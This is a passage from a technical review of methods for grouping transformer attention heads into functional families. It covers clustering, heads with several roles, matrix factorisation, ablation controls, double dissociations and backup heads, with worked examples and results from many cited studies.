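### Matching families without shared numbering

An analyst can compare families across two models by scoring both models' heads on the same roles and scaling the scores separately within each model. The analyst clusters each model's heads, then assigns every head in the second model to the nearest family centre from the first. This gives two groupings of the second model's heads, which the analyst can compare using the ARI. Tibshirani and Walther proposed a similar check for two samples of data, called prediction strength.

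Each model still needs its own test for separate groups. In the six-head example, model A has no gap, but the family centres from model B divide its heads exactly as k-means does, so the ARI is 1.

Comparing families between two models is a stricter test when some kinds of task are held out. The analyst matches families using the other tasks, then checks whether the matched families also have similar average scores on the held-out ones. The agreement between retrained copies of one model gives a realistic upper limit, and shuffling the second model's family labels within layers gives the chance level.

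Another way to compare two models is to calculate the correlations between roles in each one and compare the two tables, which avoids matching heads. *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs* does something similar when it finds the same groups of tasks in nine models. This comparison can show that two models relate the tasks in the same way, but the tasks could form clear groups even if the heads form a continuum.

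Matching should also allow two families in one model to correspond to a single family in another. Kadir and Sonntag compared two published types of visual head, one found by tracking panels in comics and the other by locating objects in photographs. In seven models other than Qwen3-VL-8B, the top 100 heads of each type shared between 25 and 86 heads. An analyst would probably call the two types separate families in the model with 25 shared heads and a single family in the model with 86.

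## Heads that have several roles

Most clustering algorithms put each head in one family, which is a problem when a head has two roles. Suppose a model has four roles and 20 specialists for each, which score 1 on their own role and 0 on the others. It also has six mixed heads, one for each pair of roles, which score 0.5 on both roles in the pair. If an analyst runs k-means with four groups, each mixed head is about equally far from two specialist families, so tiny errors in the scores determine which one it joins.

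With five groups, k-means puts the six mixed heads in their own family, whose centre scores 0.25 on every role. Each mixed head is 0.5 from that centre and 0.71 from the nearest specialists. The head for roles 1 and 2 is now in the same family as the head for roles 3 and 4, although they share no roles. An analyst would probably call this family "general-purpose", but no head in it has more than two roles.

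### Evidence from BERT and GPT-2 small

Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, tested each of BERT's 144 heads for several roles separately, so one head could have more than one. For each role, they listed the tokens a head should attend to and divided the head's average attention to those tokens by its average attention to all the tokens in the text. This score is much like Xu's selectivity ratio. A head had the role if its mean score was significantly above 3. In versions of BERT trained for four tasks, between 42 and 89 per cent of syntactic heads, and 71 per cent on average, were also local heads, which attend to tokens at most two positions away.

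Pande and colleagues attribute the overlap to the fact that grammatically related words are often neighbours. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that the heads have two roles. A head could ignore grammar and spread its attention evenly over the five tokens within two positions, including the current one. In a text of 30 tokens, its local score would be 0.2 divided by 1/30, or 6. If a share $q$ of related words falls within that range, its syntactic score would be $6q$, so it would pass as a syntactic head whenever $q$ is more than half. A better test would compare attention to related words with attention to unrelated words at the same distance. Voita and colleagues had already partly controlled for distance by requiring syntactic heads to beat a baseline that used only position.

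Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined every head in GPT-2 small without choosing a task battery. For each layer, they joined the outputs of its 12 heads into one long vector and trained a sparse autoencoder to rebuild that vector as a sum of a few features. Each feature $i$ has a direction $d_i$, which divides into 12 slices, one per head. The relative length of slice $k$ estimates how much of the feature head $k$ writes:

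$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

If a feature's slices have length 3 for one head, 1 for three others and 0 for the rest, the first head's share is 0.5. For each head, the researchers took the ten features with the highest shares and read the passages that activated them most. All ten features seemed closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads. The researchers concluded that at least 90 per cent of heads have several unrelated roles.

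This figure depends on a person's judgement of what counts as related. All ten features of one head in layer 5 track the context of a passage. The researchers counted it as having several roles because some of the contexts were unrelated, but they accepted that it might be a general "context" head. Another eight heads had only one or two features that didn't fit. Counting those heads as having a single role would lower the estimate to 85 per cent.

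Examining ten features can also miss a role, which would make the estimate too low, and a badly learned feature can suggest a role that doesn't exist. In samples of 30 features per layer, about a fifth had no clear interpretation. The features of one head in layer 10 suggested that it copies numbers and completes web addresses. Kissane and colleagues tested this by ablating the head, which harmed both tasks more than ablating other heads in the layer did.

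A head can also seem to have several roles because one operation is useful in several tasks. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found heads that attend to several relations between words, or that improve translation when the researchers strengthen the heads' attention to those relations. The paper suggests that the output of these heads has a shared component that helps with several tasks.

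Training can nevertheless give a single head several distinct roles, at least when heads are scarce. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) describes small attention models trained on two regression tasks. With four heads, each task uses its own pair, but with three, every head contributes to both tasks, and one has a negative role in the first and a positive role in the second. A language model presumably performs many more functions than it has heads, so we should expect some heads to have several roles.

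### Heads that oppose the rest of their family

A function vector is a sum of head outputs that encodes a task. If researchers extract one from prompts that give examples of antonyms and insert it into a prompt without examples, the model can start producing antonyms. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found that some of the heads thought to supply this vector make the correct answer less likely, so these heads may not be the single family they appear to be.

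Each prompt showed four pairs of digits labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as "A if the sum is above 7", followed by a fifth pair for the model to label. Wang selected heads that were sensitive to the example labels and measured each one's direct effect by patching. Let $R$ be the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. A head's score is

$$d_h = \operatorname{mean}\left[\frac{R_{\text{patched}} - R_{\text{changed rule}}}{R_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{changed rule}}}\right],$$

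so a positive score means that the head moves the model towards the answer under the original rule. Wang called heads with scores of at least 0.05 writers and those at −0.05 or below cancellers. Across two kinds of rule and three Pythia models, this gave 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head again if it qualified under both kinds of rule.

On 500 new prompts for each model and kind of rule, ablating the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six cases. Ablating the writers lowered it by 0.6 to 23.4 points. In one case with Pythia 410M, ablating the writers changed $R$ by −0.25 and ablating the cancellers changed it by +0.29. Ablating both left $R$ unchanged, so a researcher who ablated only the whole family would have concluded that the family had no effect.

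Of the 111 heads that passed the significance test, counted the same way, Wang set aside 30 because their scores were between −0.05 and 0.05. These thresholds removed the heads in the middle, so the results don't show two populations with a gap between them. The models were also poor at the task, with accuracies of 55 to 61 per cent on a choice between two labels. But the signs of the scores correctly predicted the effects on new prompts, so grouping heads without regard to sign would hide a real difference.

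The sign of a head's effect can also change with the task. Ablating one group of cancellers lowered the correct answer's score on antonyms by 1.56 on the model's internal scale, so those heads support antonyms while opposing the digit rule. In a matrix with both tasks, the group's scores would have opposite signs in the two rows. A single profile also cannot record the dependence on other active heads that Nam and colleagues found.

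### Graded membership and matrix factorisation

One alternative is the graded membership that c-means provides. In its usual version, the membership of head $h$ in family $c$ depends on its distance $d_{hc}$ from the family's centre:

$$u_{hc} = \frac{1/d_{hc}^2}{\sum_j 1/d_{hj}^2}$$

A head's memberships always add up to 1, so a head that performs two roles can get the same memberships as a head that performs neither. Suppose two families have centres at (1, 0) and (0, 1). A head that performs both roles has a profile of (1, 1), and a head that performs neither has a profile of (0, 0). Each profile is at distance 1 from both centres, so both heads get a membership of 0.5 in each family.

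Non-negative matrix factorisation avoids this problem. It approximates the role-by-head matrix $X$ as a product of two smaller matrices with no negative entries:

$$X \approx WH, \qquad W \ge 0,\; H \ge 0$$

Each column of $W$ is a pattern of roles that tend to occur together, and each column of $H$ gives one head's weights on those patterns. The algorithm adjusts both matrices to minimise the squared error. In the invented example below, the first pattern is (1, 0.5, 0, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 1, 0.5).

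| Head | Induction | Retrieval | Addition | Comparison | Weight on pattern 1 | Weight on pattern 2 | Effective number of roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.6 |

The weights show that C does both kinds of work and D does very little of either. With two groups, k-means would have to put C with either A or B.

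The patterns are not always unique, however. Suppose A and B did not exist, and the most specialised heads had weights of (0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.6). The algorithm could then use those two heads' profiles as its patterns and fit the matrix just as well. C would have a weight of two thirds on each. Every head has two roles in the first factorisation, but two of them become pure specialists in the second. Determining the patterns therefore requires heads that are close to a single pattern.

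The scores must also be non-negative, but ablation and patching scores are often negative. Setting negative scores to zero would erase Wang's cancellers, so it is better to give each task two rows, one for how much a head helps and one for how much it hinders.

The last column of the table measures how concentrated a profile is, without assigning any families. If $s_r$ is the head's score on role $r$, the effective number of roles is

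$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_r s_r\right)^2}{\sum_r s_r^2}.$$

It equals 1 for a head that scores on a single role and 4 for one that scores equally on four. Like cosine, it ignores overall strength, so C and D get the same value. It should be reported alongside the head's strength and the reliability of its scores.

The results of these methods depend on which tasks are in the battery. If nine tasks test induction, a head that performs only induction appears to have nine roles. Factorisation would put the nine tasks in one pattern, but it would count errors on that pattern nine times. If few patterns are allowed, it might therefore ignore an operation that only one task tests. If tasks share an answer format, a pattern may represent the format. The analyst also chooses the number of patterns, and adding one never raises the best achievable error, so the result should be checked with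 the same null models and held-out tasks as a clustering.

Whether a head appears to have one role or several can depend on how broadly the roles are defined. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral 7B while the model read passages from four novels, and divided it among twelve operations. These included attending to the previous token, to tokens 9 to 16 back, and to tokens 17 to 64 back. Excluding attention to sink tokens, the median head's main operation accounted for only 23 per cent of its attention. Oskin classed 1,005 heads as diffuse, 18 as mixed and one as nearly pure. When Oskin merged the twelve operations into four broader ones, 191 heads counted as nearly pure.

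Both counts used the same attention data. A head whose attention fades smoothly with distance has several operations in the first list only because Oskin cut distance into bands. But more than 800 heads were still mixed with the broader list, so the bands do not explain all the mixing. The averages also cannot show whether a head mixes operations at every token or switches between them.

### Units smaller than a head

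If a head has several functions, ablating it disrupts all of them. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a 2026 review, points out that ablation can show that such a head is important without showing what it does. Some researchers therefore divide heads into smaller units.

A head's value matrix $W_V$ and output matrix $W_O$ together determine what it writes when it attends to a token. Singular value decomposition splits their product into separate channels:

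$$W_O W_V = \sum_i \sigma_i\, a_i b_i^{\top}$$

Channel $i$ measures how much of direction $b_i$ the token's vector contains, multiplies that by $\sigma_i$, and writes the result along direction $a_i$. The $b_i$ are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the $a_i$. A head in GPT-2 small has about 64 such channels, and the matrix that compares queries with keys splits into channels in the same way.

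*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) gave every channel in GPT-2 small, including those in the multi-layer perceptrons, an adjustable mask, and trained the masks to close as many channels as possible while keeping the model's predictions similar to the original. About 9 per cent of the channels remained for the John and Mary task, 5 per cent for giving a later year and 3 per cent for choosing a pronoun. Accuracy fell from 79 to 70 per cent on the John and Mary task and from 77 to 75 per cent on pronouns. The result for the year task was less convincing, with an exact-match score of only 0.33.

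Ahmad and colleagues looked closely at one name-mover head. One of its channels responds positively to names and negatively to actions such as "went", another responds strongly to names, and a third responds to the first token of the text at least 20 times as strongly as to later tokens. The third is clearly different from the others. The first two may be one function that the decomposition has split, because the decomposition must use perpendicular directions even if the model's functions are not perpendicular. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully established what each channel causes.

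Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, use singular vectors to place heads in a continuous space. They object that researchers keep naming new types of head without showing how the types are related. A continuous space can show those relations, but heads could still form tight groups within it, so using one does not settle whether families exist.

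Some functions are spread over several heads, so dividing each head separately cannot recover them. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained a replacement for each attention layer, made of many small units that each write in a single direction. In Pythia 160M, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads in each layer. About a quarter of the units correspond to work spread over several of the original heads. One unit that predicts "you" by induction draws almost equally on two induction heads in the same layer.

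The units can be very specific. When Llama 3.1 8B processes "36+62=", one unit responds to first numbers from 27 to 43, another to those ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to those ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. An "addition" role would include all three units, but clustering might separate them into three families.

### Modularity that single neurons do not show

Saha and colleagues ask whether two functions occupy separate parts of a whole layer's activity, regardless of which neurons or heads produce it. They transform the activity vector $x$ into $z = Qx$ and divide $z$ into a block for each function and a remainder. They compare three kinds of matrix $Q$. A permutation only reorders the neurons, a rotation mixes them but preserves distances and angles, and a general invertible matrix can also stretch and skew the space.

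For recurrent networks, $Q$ is trained so that each block contains enough information for its own task, and the blocks are then ablated. The index of double dissociation is the smaller of the two drops in accuracy on the blocks' own tasks minus the larger of the two drops on the other tasks, or zero if the difference is negative. If ablating the blocks lowers accuracy on their own tasks by 40 and 35 percentage points, and on the other tasks by 5 and 10, the index is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25. In networks that had to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, the index was close to zero when $Q$ was a permutation or a rotation, but reached about 0.28 when $Q$ could be any invertible matrix.

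They also tested several families of vision models and three language models, GPT-2 XL, Pythia 410M and Pythia 160M. For language, they trained one block to match paraphrases and the other to match sentences with the same grammar but different words. They then measured how much more often each block found its own kind of match than the other block did, as a fraction of its own success rate. The table gives the results for the top match in one language model.

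| Transformation | Grammar block's advantage | Meaning block's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Rotation | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Invertible matrix | 0.94 | 0.66 |

A flexible transformation might create such a separation by itself, so the researchers ran controls. In the motion and colour networks, the index in this comparison averaged 0.26 for the trained matrices, 0.001 for random matrices that stretched the space by the same amounts, and 0.01 for matrices trained on shuffled answers. The method also failed, as it should, to separate pairs of tasks that share much of their computation, where the index never exceeded 0.052.

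These results are only indirect evidence about attention heads. The language experiments used activity averaged over all the tokens in a sentence, which combines the contributions of many heads and multi-layer perceptrons. They also tested matching rather than ablation. The researchers chose the two functions in advance, so the results do not show how many functions the model has or whether they form families.

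### Why whole heads may still be the right units

The boundaries between heads are built into the architecture. Each head has its own softmax, so all the channels that write its output use the same attention weights. The channels that compare queries with keys also do not choose tokens independently, because the head sums their contributions into one score before the softmax.

The boundaries inside a head are much less definite. For any invertible matrix $M$ of the right size,

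$$(W_O M^{-1})(M W_V) = W_O W_V,$$

so changing the head's internal coordinates leaves its output unchanged. Singular value decomposition gives a consistent way to choose coordinates, but the model does not have to organise its functions along them. Two heads with different attention patterns cannot generally exchange parts of their outputs in this way.

Analyzing whole heads has also been useful in practice. The best-known study of the names task, cited by Tan et al., explained how GPT-2 small completes the task using 26 heads in seven functional classes. He et al. note that induction, unlike many other functions, is mostly carried out by single heads. An engineer who wants to replace heads with ones that need less compute also has to know what each whole head contributes, including any secondary role.

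Studying smaller units gives a researcher more chances to find a pattern by luck. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,216 query–key channels. If a unit with no real role has a 1 per cent chance of looking like a specialist, we would expect one or two false specialists among the heads and about 92 among the channels. Rotating a layer gives even more freedom to fit a chance pattern. Pythia 410M's residual stream has 1,024 dimensions, so a rotation has 523,776 adjustable angles, but Saha and colleagues trained theirs on 3,900 sentence pairs. They tested it on different sentences, which is essential with so many adjustable angles.

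A study that divides heads into channels along their singular directions should repeat the analysis with randomly rotated directions inside each head. If the random directions give equally clear families on held-out tasks, there is no reason to prefer the singular ones. If the singular directions do better, the researcher can test whether they also predict the effects of new ablations better than the whole heads' profiles do.

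## Testing a family by switching heads off

Ablating, or switching off, a whole family of heads tests what the model uses that family for. The results go in a table with one row for each ablated family and one column for each task. Each cell in the invented example below gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points, followed in brackets by the mean and standard deviation of the drop for many random sets of heads.

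| Heads switched off | Retrieval | Arithmetic | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family 1 | 42 (17 ± 6) | 6 (20 ± 6) | 6 (17 ± 5) |
| Family 2 | 30 (23 ± 6) | 36 (27 ± 7) | 6 (22 ± 5) |
| Family 3 | 13 (12 ± 5) | 15 (15 ± 5) | 11 (12 ± 4) |

Each random control set has the same number of heads as the family, comes from the same layers, and causes the same average damage over the three tasks when switched off. Switching off family 1 damages retrieval far more than switching off its controls does, and damages the other tasks far less. Switching off family 2 does little damage to grammar but doesn't clearly damage either of the other two tasks more than the other, so the family may contain heads that both need. Family 3 is no different from other heads of the same importance, so it doesn't deserve a functional name.

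### Choosing the random heads

Control heads are matched to the family by layer because removing heads from some layers does more damage than removing them from others. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) reversed the sign of the outputs of heads in Mistral 7B that seemed to help produce country names. It then compared the effect with that of reversing ten random sets of other heads, matched in number and layer. Reversing eight country heads noticeably harmed performance on questions whose answer was a country and did less harm on other questions, while the random sets had little effect on either.

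A large family can leave too few heads for a control set that doesn't overlap with it. In one condition, *Thought Anchors* (2025) ablated 512 heads, more than a quarter of the model's heads, including most of those in some late layers. If a family takes up 60 per cent of a layer, a control set of the same size from that layer has to share at least 20 per cent of the layer's heads with it.

Comparing a family with random heads matched by number and layer is still not enough. Switching off Huang's copying heads had about eight times the effect of switching off random heads from the same layers, but the difference was no longer significant once Huang subtracted their effect on addition.

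Controls should therefore match the family's overall importance too. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched their chosen heads in depth, damage to the task and total change in the model's output. For a family-by-task table, the experimenter can choose controls that do the same average damage across all tasks, then check whether the family's damage is concentrated on one task. If the family contains the model's most important heads, there may be no good match, and the experimenter should report how closely the controls matched.

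### Single and double dissociation

In a single dissociation, ablating a set of heads impairs one function and spares another. Ablating Family 1 produces one, because the model loses most of its retrieval ability but little of its arithmetic. This supports the claim that the model can do arithmetic without those heads. Retrieval is unlikely to be just a fragile task that suffers from any damage, because ablating random control sets of equal importance harms arithmetic slightly more than retrieval.

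A double dissociation also requires a second set of heads with the opposite effect. Families 1 and 2 don't show a double dissociation, because ablating family 2 harms both tasks. A double dissociation supports the stronger claim that each function can continue without the other's heads. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* calls this evidence of relative functional independence. It adds that the inference is traditionally thought to assume that the mind is modular, an assumption critics dispute. Researchers studying head families can't assume modularity, because they are trying to establish it.

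Some studies use a weaker standard, which only requires that ablating a family harm its own task more than the other family's. Two families could meet it if ablating either one lowered scores by 40 points on its own task and 30 on the other's, even though each ablation would harm both tasks.

Even a strict double dissociation does not show that heads form separate groups. If the evenly spaced scores in model A were ablation effects, removing heads 1 and 6 separately would give a double dissociation, although the four heads between them would have intermediate effects.

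It also doesn't show that each part serves only one function. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a network that Plaut trained in 1995 to link written words to their meanings. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so they made better use of the network's recurrent connections and depended less on its feed-forward connections. Damaging the feed-forward connections mainly impaired performance on abstract words, and damaging the recurrent ones mainly impaired performance on concrete words, even though both sets of connections served both kinds of word.

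Switching off either of two families of attention heads could impair only that family's task even if both perform the same operation, because they handle different inputs. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained networks to add two separate pairs of numbers, then found which weights each sum needed. In a recurrent network, removing the weights for the first sum reduced accuracy on that sum to 2 per cent and left the second at 100. Removing the weights for the second sum left the first at 99 per cent and reduced the second to 2. The network had learned addition twice, in separate weights.

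A double dissociation can also arise by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* presents a network with a single mechanism that still shows apparent double dissociations, and argues that they are just the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose ablating random sets of heads harms two tasks equally on average, and the difference in harm has a standard deviation of 5 points. Among 20 random sets, the most lopsided in each direction would harm one task about 9 points more than the other. An experimenter who picks two families from many candidates should therefore compare them with the most lopsided of as many random sets as there were candidates.

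### Retrieval and recall heads in *Cognitive Mirrors*

*Cognitive Mirrors* identified heads with a classifier trained to recognise eight functions, and it reports a small part of a family-by-task table. The researchers masked heads by multiplying their output by a number close to zero. They counted an answer as unaffected if it was similar to the model's original answer by at least one of three measures, and they called the share of unaffected answers "accuracy". A wrong answer therefore counts as accurate if it stays the same. They also used COMET, a graded similarity measure developed for evaluating translations.

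| Model | Heads masked | Retrieval accuracy | Recall accuracy | Retrieval COMET | Recall COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 84.7 | 83.8 | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Retrieval | 8.2 | 33.3 | 45.0 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Recall | 75.3 | 38.4 | 86.8 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | Random | 75.3 | 53.5 | 92.8 | 89.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | Retrieval | 38.2 | 57.6 | 59.2 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | Recall | 71.2 | 30.3 | 83.3 | 64.8 |

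In Llama, masking the retrieval heads lowered recall accuracy slightly more than masking the recall heads did. The percentages fit a test with 99 recall steps, so 33 answers were unaffected in the first case and 38 in the second. This difference could easily be chance, because even if the two maskings gave different results on only five steps, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.06.

The comparison with random heads is much clearer. Masking the retrieval heads reduced the number of unaffected recall answers from 83 to 33. Masking the recall heads also badly damaged recall but lowered retrieval accuracy by only 9 points. By this measure, Llama shows a single dissociation, because its recall depends heavily on both sets of heads while its retrieval depends little on the recall heads.

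Measured by COMET, masking the recall heads lowered recall by 31 points, and masking the retrieval heads lowered it by 16. COMET and accuracy can disagree because accuracy uses thresholds, so an answer that changes just enough to fail counts the same as one that becomes gibberish. The COMET results meet the weaker standard for a double dissociation, but masking the retrieval heads still harms recall.

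In Qwen, the accuracy figures show a double dissociation, since masking either set of heads harmed its own function and left the other close to the random control. But masking random heads changed nearly half of the recall answers. Masking either set also lowered the other function's COMET score by about 10 points.

These results make separate families more plausible in Qwen but don't support two independent families in Llama. The asymmetry in Llama could arise from overlap between the two lists, which contain 118 and 105 of the model's 1,024 heads. Even random lists of those sizes would share about 12. Recall prompts also contain the main question and earlier answers, which the model may need its retrieval heads to read. The retrieval heads are also concentrated in the middle layers, while the random controls match them only in number, so some of the damage may come from switching off so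 many heads at similar depths.

Testing each of the eight functions with each function's heads masked in turn would give 64 results per model. The paper gives four of these for each of two models. It also reports how masking each function's own heads affected that function in six models, which makes 48 cases. Masking a function's own heads usually reduced accuracy much more than masking random heads, but in at least four cases it did not. In Llama 3.2 3B, for example, accuracy on mathematics was 80.1 per cent with the mathematics heads masked and 69.7 per cent with random heads masked.

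The researchers also masked Llama's retrieval heads throughout a chain of steps, and accuracy on later mathematics, reasoning and decision steps fell to zero. They interpret this as evidence of a hierarchy in which higher functions depend on lower ones. But the wrong answers from the retrieval steps became part of the later prompts. To test whether the later steps need the retrieval heads themselves, the researchers could mask those heads but supply the correct answers to the earlier steps.

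### Copying words and copying meanings

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) report a clearer double dissociation between heads that copy individual tokens and heads that copy whole words or names. They scored heads by activation patching. Patching a token head raises the probability of the next token in random text. Patching a concept head just before a multi-token name raises the probability of the name's second token. The two scores were uncorrelated, and few heads ranked high on both.

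They then tested the heads on different tasks, in which the model saw a list of ten words and had to produce a matching list. In Llama 2 7B, ablating the concept heads impaired translation, synonyms and antonyms but not verbatim copying. Ablating the token heads stopped the model from copying nonsense but did not impair tasks that depend on meaning. With 32 token heads ablated, the model paraphrased sentences that it would otherwise have copied exactly.

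Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B gave similar results, but the effects of ablating token heads were less clear in Pythia 6.9B. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, where token heads may help with meaning too. The results are good evidence that the two functions can work independently, but some heads attend in both ways, so the boundary between the two types may not be clear.

Copying lists of English words still worked after either set of heads was ablated, presumably because the other set can also do it. If the researchers had tested only this task, neither set would have seemed to matter.

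### When two families share heads

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that a prompt demonstrates. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2 per cent of heads of each type did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the others. But the top heads of one type usually ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for the other, so the two sets overlap more as an experimenter ablates more heads.

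The researchers ablated between 1 and 20 per cent of heads and measured how well the models learned tasks from ten examples in the prompt. At first, both types seemed to matter, because ablating either did more damage than ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads did more damage than ablating induction heads, but the gap narrowed as the researchers ablated more heads.

They then repeated the experiment, leaving the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads in place when ablating induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads did about as little damage as ablating random heads. Ablating the remaining function-vector heads still did substantial damage. Much of the apparent effect of induction heads had therefore come from heads that also scored high as function-vector heads.

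The result also depends on how learning from context is measured. Earlier work had measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Ablating induction heads affected this measure more than ablating the other type did in models with at least 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank in larger models. This is a rough double dissociation, in which each type of head matters more for one of two measures that researchers had treated as the same ability.

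Excluding shared heads from an ablation does not reveal what those heads do, since ablating a head removes all its functions. It can also break up a set of heads that matters only as a whole. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looks for sets of heads whose removal makes a model's answers resemble those of people with aphasia, as judged by a classifier. The researchers found one set using a task about Cinderella and another using a task about a sandwich. In seven pairs of overlapping sets, removing only the shared heads never produced the impairment, and neither did removing only the heads unique to one set. Removing both sets mostly produced scrambled text. Experimenters should therefore report the effects of removing the whole family, only its shared heads, and only its unshared heads.

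### Moving a head's output to another prompt

To find out what heads contribute as well as whether they matter, Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, applied four tests to heads in versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

- **Necessity:** does removing the head harm one kind of task more than the others?
- **Decodability:** can a simple classifier identify the task from the head's output?
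- **Reversal:** after an ablation, does restoring the head's original output repair the damage on the same prompt?
- **Transfer:** does moving the head's output to another prompt make the model perform the first prompt's operation?

The tasks were arithmetic, number comparison, digit properties, dates and clock times, with factual questions as a control. This gave 18 combinations of model and task. In 13 of them, Quirke found a set of five heads whose removal had a clean effect, harming the chosen task more than any other. But an effect could count as clean even if other tasks were also harmed. Removing Llama's date heads counted as clean even though it roughly halved the probability of correct answers on another kind of task.

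For the transfer test, Quirke moved a head's output from a source prompt to a target prompt with a different operation, such as adding hours instead of subtracting them. In one control, the two prompts had the same operation, and in another they had the same answer but different operations. If either control changed the target's answer scores as much as the main test did, the head was probably carrying general information about the prompt or the answer.

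Qwen's leading head for clock times passed the first three tests. Restoring its output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82 per cent of the ablation damage. When Quirke moved its output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.21. The corresponding rise was 1.34 when the source prompt used the same operation as the target. The head evidently carried something about the prompt, but there was no sign that it carried the instruction to add.

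Quirke reports transfer results for eight heads or sets of heads. Restoring the output of each had repaired most of the damage, but none transferred the operation. In three cases the controls also changed the scores, and in the other five the effect was close to zero or in the wrong direction. These cases cover five combinations of model and task. Quirke ran the full test with controls on about eight of the 15 combinations that involved computation.

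The method can detect some transferable states. Adding a known function vector to a prompt that did not specify the task raised Qwen's success rate from 27 to 80 per cent. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite operation, a case closer to the main tests. In small models trained for the purpose, a similar intervention overrode the requested operation in one of three training runs. The models from the other two runs did not form a state strong enough to test. The failures with attention heads are therefore only weak evidence that no transferable state exists.

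A family can be real even if it fails the transfer test, because its heads may maintain information that an operation needs. Failing the test does limit what researchers can call the family. Quirke's results for Qwen fit the label "heads needed for clock-time questions", but they aren't enough to justify "time-addition heads".

### When other heads take over

Let $D(A)$ be the damage from removing head $A$, and $D(A,B)$ the damage from removing $A$ and $B$ together. Their interaction is

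$$I(A,B) = D(A,B) - D(A) - D(B).$$

If either head can do the job alone, removing one doesn't lower the score but removing both might lower it by 40 points, so the interaction is +40. If the job needs both heads, removing either or both lowers the score by 40 points, so the interaction is −40. Adding up the single-head effects would underestimate the family's importance in the first case and double it in the second.

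Gong and colleagues measured this in the names task with GPT-2 small. The model normally favours "Mary" over "John" by a margin of 2.57. Removing the three main name-mover heads changed that margin by only 0.28, because eight known backup heads compensated. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Ablating only the three main heads would have made a real family look unimportant.

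To find backups, the researchers measure how much more each head matters after the main heads are gone. If $S$ is the main set and $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output from removing head $u$, the score is

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed after } S) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed from the intact model}).$$

This score ranked a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best score from the intact model. Removing random sets of heads matched for damage and depth, instead of the main heads, lowered the 94 per cent to 40, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

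A perfectly dormant backup head has an ablation score of zero, the same as a head with no role in the task, so clustering ablation profiles would put it among the inactive heads. Scoring every head again after removing a suspected family takes only about twice as many runs as ordinary single-head ablation, and the results can form extra rows in the role-by-head matrix. But the researcher has to know which heads to remove first. That can be difficult when several sets of heads are each sufficient for a task, as Nam and colleagues found.

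A model can appear to compensate for removed heads even when no other head takes over their work. Suppose one group of heads adds 3 points to the correct answer's score and a later group subtracts a third of whatever the first group adds, for a total of 2. Removing half of the first group's contribution leaves 1.5, and the later group then subtracts only 0.5, for a total of 1. The total falls by 1 point instead of 1.5 because the later group subtracts less.

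*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this kind of opposition is already present in the intact model. In the names task, all seven heads that followed the paper's rule for how effects vary with the size of an intervention were counterweights of this kind. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) finds both mechanisms in Pythia 410M. As the experimenters removed ten retrieval heads one by one, the backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copying gradually stopped suppressing it. Measuring the remaining heads' contributions before and after an ablation can therefore show whether they have taken over for the removed heads or only stopped opposing them.

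Redundancy may also grow with model size. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, ablating the selected heads impaired the 14-million-parameter model's interpretation of ambiguous words but had only a small effect on the 410-million-parameter model, possibly because more heads in the larger model do overlapping work. If removing a family has no effect, that is therefore weak evidence against the family unless the experimenter has also looked for backup heads.

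### Testing a family on the tasks that defined it

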